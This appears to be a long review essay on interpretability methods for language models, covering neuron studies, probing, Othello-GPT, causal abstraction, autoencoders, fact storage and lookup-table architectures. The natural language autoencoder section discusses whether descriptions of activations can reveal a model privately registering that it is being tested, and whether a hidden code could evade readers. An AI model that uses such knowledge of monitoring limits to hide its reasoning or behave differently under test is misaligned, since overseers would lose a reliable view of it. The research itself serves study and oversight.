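Superposition had been one of the main reasons to expect little from studying individual neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had greatly overestimated the problem. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

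One of the essay's examples fits the idea of an implicit vocabulary well. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the strings that activate this neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture to anyone who didn't know the order in which the model had learned them. Cammarata thinks most apparently unrelated mixtures arise this way.

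In November, Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, known as experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

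Finding few strong activations in one model doesn't mean that every model has few. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand how a model processes one token.

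The work most relevant to the athlete lookup is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel, so unrelated inputs lead it to add the same thing. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

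This helps explain some of the puzzling results from 2023, including the baseball neuron. If neurons specialise in the concept they write, that would explain why different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons, except for some overlap between the two facts whose answers are years.

But the researchers who studied athletes had already found that neuron, and they couldn't tell from what it wrote how it distinguished baseball players from everyone else. A neuron's output can be simple to describe even if its input weights encode a memorised list. If their argument about memorisation is right, anyone who applies the new methods to the same five layers of Pythia should find many neurons that clearly write "baseball" or "basketball", but no rule for which names activate them.

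## Reading what an unopened component produces

The Google DeepMind team recommended treating the athlete lookup as a black box and studying the vectors it produces. That requires turning a few thousand numbers into something a person can understand. The tools for this range from a single matrix to a second language model, and none of them requires knowing how the vector was computed. A more powerful tool can find more in the vector, but it can also work out more of the answer itself, in which case a correct reading partly reflects the tool's own abilities.

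### Linear probes and their controls

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs and records the activation vector h for each one. If the property has three possible values, the probe is a matrix W with three rows, and it predicts

p = softmax(Wh)

where softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and leaves the network alone. Barez and colleagues describe how, between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build up a large catalogue of what activations contain, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

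A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Another is the accuracy of the same probe trained on a network with random weights, which shows how much comes from the architecture alone. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang added the control task, in which every word gets a random label and a second probe has to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorizing them. If it does nearly as well as the first probe, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

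Powerful probes are a problem because activations usually preserve the whole input. If no two texts produce the same vector, the vector determines the text, and a large enough probe could recover the text and work out the property from scratch. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the vectors are almost always unique in this way, even in transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Researchers have suggested several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, for example by counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors, but none became the agreed standard.

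Using only linear probes avoids most of this but may miss properties that the network stores in another form. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that probing for syntax already requires a quadratic formula. As a compromise, it proposes allowing only families of probes that stay the same when the activation space is stretched, rotated or shifted.

### Othello-GPT

The choice between linear and non-linear probes mattered a great deal for Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues (2022) trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs are on the board from the start, which leaves 60 squares to play on, and each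 of these is one token. The network has eight layers and learned to predict legal moves from the earlier moves in randomly played games. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with a hidden layer did very well, so they concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and found that a linear probe was enough.

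| Method | Best accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0% |
| Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe's inability to multiply explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t can reproduce their product. A linear probe could therefore recognise the empty squares but would have to guess the colours of the discs. Slightly more than half the squares are occupied on average over a game, so this would give an accuracy of about 73%, close to the 75% in the table. A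 probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication. The non-linear probe's results correctly indicated that the activations determine the board, but the probe probably carried out the last step of the computation itself.

A probe can't show whether the network uses the board, so both groups edited it. Nanda and colleagues took the probe's direction d for a square, such as the direction for "mine", and added a multiple of it to the residual stream x at each layer:

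x → x + αd

If the network uses this direction, its predictions should change to the moves that would be legal on the edited board. On 1,000 test positions, the unedited network averaged 2.72 errors in predicting those moves, and the edit reduced this to 0.10. Li and colleagues' earlier method, which repeatedly adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output changed, left 0.12. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have been recalling similar games from its training data.

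In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they all learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

### From moves to a board

At this point researchers had good evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board state from the moves and then uses it to predict legal moves, but both steps were still black boxes. The linear directions helped to open the first one. Because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, researchers can measure how much each component adds along a given direction.

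A square stops being empty when someone plays there and never becomes empty again, so the first layer's attention heads can track empty squares just by passing on which moves have occurred. Nanda and colleagues used the weights to calculate what these heads output when they attend to a move. On average, this output pointed almost directly away from the "empty" direction for that square, with a cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them.

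Colours are much harder, since a disc can change colour many times. A person would update the board after each move, but a network with eight layers can't carry out up to 60 updates in a row. From about the middle of the game onwards, the network sometimes had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board, increasingly so towards the end. Editing the board still changed the predictions in those positions, so the network seems to use both the board and some shorter route to the legal moves.

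In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons found what looked like a large collection of local rules. One neuron in the second layer is active when the last move was A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also wrong in some cases where one of the discs on B4 and C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct it. The second black box looked similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and in three of the later layers the researchers found neurons that identify about three-quarters of them almost perfectly, each for a single square. They couldn't rule out that the network also contains a more general algorithm, but thought it more likely that it contains only the rules.

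These findings are consistent with the probes and the edits, but they change what people can infer from them. The mechanism is closer to a long list of rules for particular squares, whose errors mostly cancel, than to the rules of Othello, which apply in the same way to every square. Saying that "the network has a model of the board" had suggested something like those general rules. A general rule would work on an unusual position, but a list of local rules might not cover it. Othello-GPT chooses an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, plausibly because its rules handle some rare positions badly. Someone who knew only the probe's 99.6% accuracy would have no particular reason to check those positions.

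### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Adding a probe's direction tests one variable at a time. Causal abstraction extends the method to a whole algorithm by testing whether changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes inside the algorithm. For the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, a simple algorithm would use one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was the first or the second person named, and then output the other person.

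To test this, a researcher looks for an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that rewrites a hidden vector in new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. The researcher runs the network on two sentences, replaces those coordinates in the first sentence's vector with their values from the second's, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the network's prediction matches what the algorithm would output after the same swap. In the usual version of the method, φ is a rotation trained to maximize this accuracy.

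Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that φ has to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
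- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Roughly, since every input has its own hidden vector, φ can assign coordinates to the vectors one at a time, using each vector only as a label. We can also choose φ so that each swap maps back to a vector from which the later layers give the required answer. φ is then a lookup table built to fit the rest of the network. It contains the algorithm, and the network supplies little more than a distinct label for each input.

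The experiments went further than the theorem by finding alignments even in networks that can't do the task. Using a small invertible neural network as φ, Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm for the giver and receiver with randomly initialized Pythia models and reached 100% accuracy. The largest model they tried, with 410 million weights, starts to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect results from step zero. When φ was a rotation, accuracy rose roughly as the model itself improved. The researchers found this intuitively appealing but couldn't give a formal reason to trust rotations more. They use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between a linear map, which may miss what the network encodes non-linearly, and an unrestricted map, which can find anything.

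The main reply comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem, though Atticus Geiger had helped to develop the method. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation, and Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network's outputs in the way the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every such fact is explanatory.

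They also think an explanation should predict what a system will do in cases nobody has examined. They imagine a child who can say whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the answers to those two questions are the same. If the child really compares the two answers, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. An arbitrary map gives no such prediction. They favor linear maps for the same reason, since later parts of a network can easily read a linear code, though they expect some representations to need more complicated geometry.

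Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. When they trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. An ordinary test on held-out sentences would have missed the problem, because maps for networks with random weights passed that test as long as the names were familiar. A researcher therefore has to choose test inputs that differ from the training inputs in some way that shouldn't matter to the algorithm. The input domain matters here too, because an alignment holds over the inputs someone has tried, and a flexible map gives little reason to expect it to hold for other inputs.

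### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and alignment maps can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts with no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, often many times more than the activation has dimensions, and tries to rebuild each activation from a few of them:

f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Df + d

The vector f holds the strength of each feature, and most of its entries should be zero. The columns of D are the dictionary directions, each with length 1. In the classic version, training minimises

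‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance between them.

As Šekrst and Geld point out, this loss does not reward features for being readable. Many features turn out to be readable, but someone still has to name them, usually by looking at the texts in which a feature is most active. Researchers then test whether the name predicts the feature's activity in other texts. A name can pass this test because it describes something that merely tends to occur with the real cause, and it may then fail on a different kind of text.

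The loss can also produce features that the network doesn't use. Suppose an activation contains two unrelated features at right angles to each other, with strengths 3 and 4. A dictionary with a direction for each incurs a penalty of (3 + 4)λ = 7λ. The combined vector has length 5, so the penalty is only 5λ for a dictionary with a single direction for the combination. If the two features often occur together, training may therefore merge them, even if the network computes them separately and later layers read them separately. Barez and colleagues list several other known problems, including duplicate features, features that are never active, and dictionaries that differ when training starts from different random numbers.

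Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the activations, because the autoencoder never receives the inputs and weights that produced them. Transcoders address this by learning to predict a layer's output from its input.

### Patchscopes

A language model can turn vectors into text, so another approach is to have it describe its own activations. Patchscopes does this. Kaplan and colleagues used it to check whether a model recognises a word split into pieces. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) illustrate the method with the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". They run a 40-layer model on the name and save the vector at "Wales" after each layer. They then give the model a second prompt that contains a few names with descriptions, such as Syria followed by "Country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder,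 "x". When the model reaches the placeholder, they replace the placeholder's vector with one of the saved ones and let the model write a description.

Repeating this for every layer shows how the model assembles the name. It takes in the tokens in reverse order, so the vector first stands for Wales, then for a princess of Wales, and only later for Diana. For most of the names tested, the descriptions became accurate within the first 20 layers. This agrees with other evidence that early layers assemble names. The method doesn't require training a probe or choosing the possible answers in advance.

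It is less clear what a correct description shows about the vector. In another test, the second prompt asks for the largest city in x, and the researchers insert a vector for Spain. If the model answers "Madrid", the vector may contain Madrid, or it may contain only Spain and the model may look up the city while processing the second prompt. Hussein and colleagues found that Patchscopes beat linear probes in the early layers on seven of eight such tasks, while probes did better in some later layers on four. We would expect this pattern if the model were completing unfinished lookups, which a linear probe can't do. They also scored generously, counting an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 outputs for any layer where they inserted the vector.

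This hardly matters for identifying which concept a vector stands for, but it matters a lot for deciding where a lookup ends, because the second run of the model can add the step the researcher is trying to locate.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic researchers combined the readable output of Patchscopes with the training objective of an autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads z and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

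‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture, which reached between 60% and 80% for three Claude models.

A private code would satisfy this objective equally well. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on ordinary summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style. There is little sign of such a code so far, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

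The descriptions have helped researchers form hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it began to answer, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the new second line ended in something other than "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house".

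The descriptions also contained many false claims. When the text was about Korean historical records, for example, a description might name a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. The rate of false claims did not fall as training continued and the reconstructions improved.

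Šekrst and Geld think this follows from the objective. They imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The second half offers the explanation, but training rewards it only if it moves the reconstruction closer to the target, whether or not it is true. In their terms, the description identifies the activation without explaining it. They accept that the edited couplet shows the state affects the rhyme, but that evidence came from changing the model's activation and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score.

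Anthropic's researchers advise checking the descriptions by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are easiest where they are least needed. Researchers can look for faulty training data, but they have no independent record of whether a model privately believes that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers showed that descriptions mention testing more often during tests than in ordinary use, and less often when a test is made more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but the same pattern would appear if the model were registering only that the prompt looks artificial.

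Other results support the distinction between identifying and explaining. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. The system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. In Chalnev's view, the 95.7% figure mainly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

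*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked the descriptions through training on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Results on all the tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about the methods the model used to solve mathematics problems and about the period when a book was written, although the reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding true claims in a short final round of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

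One of their tests was close to a test of mechanism. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers tried to tell from the description whether the mark had caused the error, meaning that the model would have answered differently without it. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements helped with this. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better verbalizer won't help, and the direct way to find out is to remove the mark and run the model again, which is how they had established whether the mark caused each error.

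## Lookup tables built on purpose

Google DeepMind's researchers couldn't work out how five layers of Pythia store which sport each athlete plays, and they came to suspect that memorised facts leave nothing to interpret. Dugan and colleagues, from Stanford's Hazy Research group, instead build networks that store arbitrary facts by a known mechanism and compare them with trained ones. Engineers have also begun to give language models real lookup tables, with entries for short strings of tokens. Their results show how much of the early layers' computation a table can replace.

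### How many weights a fact takes

The Stanford group treats a fact as a pair of vectors: a key, such as the model's vector for "France", and a value, such as the one for "Paris". An MLP g stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other:

g(key) · right value > g(key) · any other value

A language model picks its most likely next token by the same comparison.

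Such a store has a minimum size. F keys with V possible values each allow V^F possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes F log₂ V bits. A million facts with a million possible values take about 20 million bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as F log V. Several studies have found that trained language models store facts at this rate.

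In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) showed how to calculate weights that reach the same rate, provided the value vectors aren't too crowded. Their construction splits the MLP into an encoder, which turns each key into a short code of m numbers, and a decoder, a single matrix D that expands the code to full length. This takes fewer weights than the obvious method of making the MLP output each complete value vector directly. For vectors of d numbers, that method needs about d weights per fact, and d is often in the thousands.

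The decoder is random. For each value, the researchers first find the best output vector u. This isn't always the value itself. If one value vector points the same way as another but is twice as long, outputting the shorter one gives the longer one a higher score, and the best output points in the opposite direction. They then fill D with random numbers and use c = Dᵀu as the code. After the decoder has expanded the code, the score of any value v is

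v · Dc = (Dᵀv) · (Dᵀu)

so the values now compete through shortened versions of their vectors, with m numbers instead of d. Shortening changes every dot product slightly and could make the wrong value win. But the chance of an error in any one comparison falls exponentially as m grows, while the number of comparisons grows only as V². By a theorem of William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss from 1984, m therefore needs to grow only as fast as log V.

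The encoder has to produce each code exactly. It is a gated MLP, which multiplies pairs of weighted sums as Llama's MLP layers do:

encoder(x) = E(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ax)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and E adds up groups of neurons. G is random and stays fixed, so each key x has fixed gate values σ(Gx) and the output depends linearly on A. Finding weights that give every key its code therefore means solving a set of linear equations. For almost any keys, a solution exists if there are at least as many unknown weights as equations. Each number in the code takes about 2F weights, for a total of about 2mF.

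In one special case, anyone could read the facts directly from the weights. Suppose the key for a pair of names has 1 in the first name's position, −1 in the surname's position and 0 elsewhere. If G is the identity matrix and σ is ReLU, only the first name's neuron has an open gate. That neuron can have a separate weight for each surname, equal to minus the number to output, which makes the layer a lookup table in the strict sense. With random gates and ordinary keys, many gates are open at once and the equations link all the weights, so no weight belongs to a single fact, even though the layer stores the same kind of list.

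The construction needs between 5 and 150 times fewer weights than an earlier one by Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Alberto Bietti, but about 20 times more than a trained MLP. When Dugan and colleagues kept the encoder-decoder split but trained both parts by gradient descent, the result needed only about four times more weights than the MLP. The remaining gap suggests that unrestricted training finds a more efficient solution than a short code followed by an expansion.

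One measure from this work, decodability, also applies to trained networks. It is the smallest margin by which the best possible outputs can separate any two values, after adjusting for length. Decodability accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the size of MLP needed to store a given number of facts, whether the researchers constructed the MLP or trained it. They tested this on random vectors that they had deliberately squashed together, which are very different from the vectors inside a language model. Still, a measure that predicts the size of both kinds of network probably reflects the task rather than one particular solution.

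### Associative memories

The same group has since connected fact storage to a much older theory. A Hebbian memory, a design from the 1970s, stores facts in a single matrix W by adding up the products of values and keys:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Multiplying W by the key k₁ gives v₁ times (k₁ · k₁), which is the right answer, plus every other value times the overlap between its key and k₁. These extra terms, called crosstalk, vanish if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space of d dimensions can contain at most d such keys.

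Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reduce the crosstalk by passing the keys through neurons first. In their simplest construction, each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the key. On average this squares the overlaps, so an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01. With n neurons and randomly spread vectors, the right value beats its closest competitor by at least

1 − C √(F log F / nd)

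where C is a constant. The number of weights is proportional to nd, so the margin stays positive if the weights grow in step with F log F, the best possible rate. A refined version, which calculates its weights from the facts instead of drawing them at random, needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP.

Garcia and colleagues also proved that any MLP is a Hebbian memory of this kind. Write φ(x) for the activations of the neurons and S for the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over a list of F examples. If S is invertible, then for any input z

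MLP(z) = (1/F) Σ MLP(xᵢ) × [φ(xᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z)]

The output for z is a sum of the outputs for the examples, weighted by how similar z is to each. This is true whatever the layer's weights are, because the output is always some matrix B times φ, so the right-hand side equals B S S⁻¹ φ(z), which is Bφ(z). The formula holds for a layer that adds numbers by a rule as well as for one that stores telephone numbers, so it isn't evidence that MLPs memorise. The description of a neuron as a sum of microfeatures fits everything in the same way.

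A store inside a transformer also has to tolerate imprecise keys, because attention heads mix in traces of other tokens. Dugan and colleagues put MLPs that already stored facts into one-layer transformers, then trained the rest of the model to find a key among irrelevant tokens and output its value. To make the transformer use the MLP, they had to remove the connections that carry information around it and prevent the attention heads from storing facts themselves. The model was then right more than 99% of the time, even after they swapped in an MLP with different facts. These two changes made the MLP a replaceable box. Pythia has neither restriction, and other parts of the model also carry information about an athlete's sport.

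### Writing the weights by hand

A group of interpretability researchers has set a public challenge to write weights that memorise random facts as efficiently as training does. Each fact assigns a random label to a pair of tokens, so there is no pattern to learn. The rules forbid gradient descent and other general-purpose optimisers, because the method is supposed to serve as an explanation of how the facts get stored.

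The organisers first trained many versions of a one-layer transformer to see which parts mattered. Adding an MLP let the network learn between 60% and 373% more facts. Attention was unnecessary, since adding a vector for the first token to a vector for the second worked at least as well. Entrants therefore write weights for a network that looks up a vector for each token, adds the two, applies ReLU and reads off a label. Its input has the same form as the athlete lookup's input for two-token names.

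In the organisers' own solution, each label has a set of neurons that all output zero when that label is correct, and these sets overlap. The input weights are all 1, 0 or −1. For each neuron, the method lists the facts for which the neuron must output zero and gives −1 to the tokens that occur most often in them. If neither token of a listed fact has −1, both get 0. All remaining tokens get 1. The two weights for a listed fact therefore never sum to more than zero, so the ReLU outputs zero, while many other pairs activate the neuron. An active neuron lowers the scores of its labels, so the correct label scores zero and a wrong label scores below zero if any of its neurons is active.

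If 90% accuracy is enough, a trained network stores about 9.7 times as many facts as this one, and the capacity of both grows with size in almost the same way. If every fact has to be right, the gap reaches about 27 times and is still widening. Keeping the hand-written input weights and training only the output weights reduces the gap to about 3.5 times in both cases.

Trained networks seem to use the opposite code. They encode a label mainly in which neurons are active, and their weights spread over a continuous range, especially when the network is close to capacity. Capacity can therefore grow at nearly the same rate under very different mechanisms.

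The organisers also found an almost perfect solution for networks with one more neuron than there are tokens in the vocabulary. Each token has its own neuron, and the extra neuron is always on. The first token silences the other tokens' neurons, and the second sets the remaining neuron's activation to the number of the label. The extra neuron supplies the thresholds for reading that number. This stores a label for every pair of tokens with only two neurons active at a time, much like the special case with one neuron per first name. The organisers doubt that training would find this solution.

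A participant found the reverse problem, where a network had room for more facts than training stored in it. Networks with normalisation but no constant terms or path around the MLP never learned more than 504 facts. When the participant copied in weights from a network trained without normalisation, the same architecture got all 672 of that network's facts right.

One of the organisers has since reported that AI agents found constructions that store about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. The agents' next task is to find constructions whose weights and activations also resemble those of trained networks, which is a better test of whether the two share a mechanism.

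A working construction shows one way a network could store facts, but finding out which way trained networks use requires further comparison. Even so, these constructions give a practical reason to study the mechanism inside a learned lookup, because someone who knows how a network stores arbitrary facts can predict some of its errors. In a Hebbian memory, looking up a name that isn't stored returns a blend of the values whose keys resemble it, and facts with similar keys are the first to get confused. We couldn't predict either effect from a table of known athletes. If Pythia's five layers were shown to work this way, we might be able to predict which sport the model will give for an athlete who wasn't in its training data.

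### SCONE: a table of frequent strings

If the early layers mostly join neighbouring tokens into words and names, a lookup table might do this with less compute. The obstacle is the number of possible strings, although most never occur in real text.

*Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCONE, a method that counts strings of two to five tokens in the training text and keeps the most common ones, from 10 million up to a billion. In the largest experiments, a string had to occur at least 21,956 times to enter the list of 10 million and 70 times to enter the list of a billion. Each listed string has its own entry. At each token, SCONE looks for the longest listed string that ends there and uses its vector in place of the token's embedding. If no listed string matches, the model uses the ordinary embedding.

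Rare entries are hard to train because they receive few updates. The team at Google tested this by enlarging an ordinary vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 97.6% of the embeddings received more than 100 updates over 100 million tokens of training, but with a vocabulary of two million, only 7.3% did. SCONE therefore uses a second transformer, trained together with the main model, to compute a vector for each short string instead of training the table directly. After training, the researchers run the second transformer once on every listed string, store the outputs and discard the transformer.

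Like the table that could replace Pythia's first MLP layer, this enumeration is larger than the network that produced it, but by a much wider margin. A billion vectors of 2,048 numbers contain about two trillion numbers, over a thousand times as many as the 1.8 billion weights of the larger network that computed them.

The table improves the model considerably. The team measured perplexity, a form of prediction error, on a mixture of 11 kinds of text:

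| Model | Strings in the table | Weights in the second transformer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | none | none | 16.08 |
| 1 billion weights | 10 million | 0.6 billion | 15.46 |
| 1 billion weights | 10 million | 1.8 billion | 15.13 |
| 1 billion weights | 1 billion | 0.6 billion | 15.19 |
| 1 billion weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 14.58 |
| 1.9 billion weights | none | none | 14.60 |

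With the largest table, the smaller model matched one that does about twice as much computation per token, although training took more computation because there were two networks to train. Tripling the size of the second transformer helped slightly more than listing a hundred times as many strings. A good entry is therefore more than an arbitrary label for a phrase, and it takes a lot of computation to produce, even when the phrase is five tokens or fewer.

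### Engram: a table with shared rows

DeepSeek's Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%, which still leaves almost ten billion pairs and about 10¹⁵ triples. Instead of listing these strings, Engram uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any string into a row number.

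*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example of such a formula. For two tokens it is

row = (last token + previous token × vocabulary size) mod number of rows

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Take a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a table of 7 rows. If the previous token is number 3 and the last is number 5, the sum is 305 and the row is 4. Tokens 1 and 2 give 102, which also leads to row 4. This is a collision, and the two strings have to share a vector. The size of the table matters too. With 100 rows instead of 7, the second term would always leave a remainder of zero, and the row would depend only on the last token.

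Engram reduces the harm from collisions by using eight tables for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own hash function, and joining the 16 results into one vector. Strings that collide in one table usually have different rows in the others. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) describes another design, which gives the most frequent strings their own rows and hashes only the rest.

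Unseen strings are a greater difficulty, because a hash function returns rows for any string, even one that never occurred in training. The contents of those rows were learned from other strings. Engram therefore multiplies the retrieved vector by a gate between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the vector matches the residual stream at that point. If the match is poor, the gate is close to zero and the retrieved vector has little effect. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But each token has eight gates, and they chose to show the ones that best fit this pattern.

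To test the design fairly, the researchers compared two models that each have 26.7 billion parameters and use the same amount of computation per token. Both split their MLP layers into small experts. The first has 72 selectable experts per layer, while the second has 55 and uses the saved parameters for the lookup tables.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts only | Experts and tables |
|---|---|---|---|
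| PopQA | facts | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | facts | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval | programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The two factual tests improved least, though one might expect a lookup table to help most with facts. The model's accuracy at finding several pieces of information in a long text also rose, from 84.2% to 97.0%. The researchers think this is because the tables take over recognising common phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning and more attention for distant text.

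Tables can replace only part of a model. In smaller models, the best results came from giving tables 20–25% of the parameters that are unused for any one token. At about 60%, models with tables did no better than models without them.

### What the early layers do next to a table

Cheng and colleagues looked for evidence that the tables reduce the amount of processing the early layers have to do. They converted the residual stream after each layer into next-token predictions and found that these predictions approached the model's final ones sooner with the tables, especially in the early layers. They also compared the vectors at the last token of named entities in the models with and without tables. The vectors at layer 5 of the model with tables were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without them.

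This fits the evidence that ordinary models use their first layers to assemble names. But the comparison uses names, where a table of short strings should help most, and leaves out punctuation and function words. It also compares only representations. A table can add a vector for "Alexander the Great" to the residual stream at layer 2, and the stream will then resemble a later stage of the other model, regardless of how that model computed its representation.

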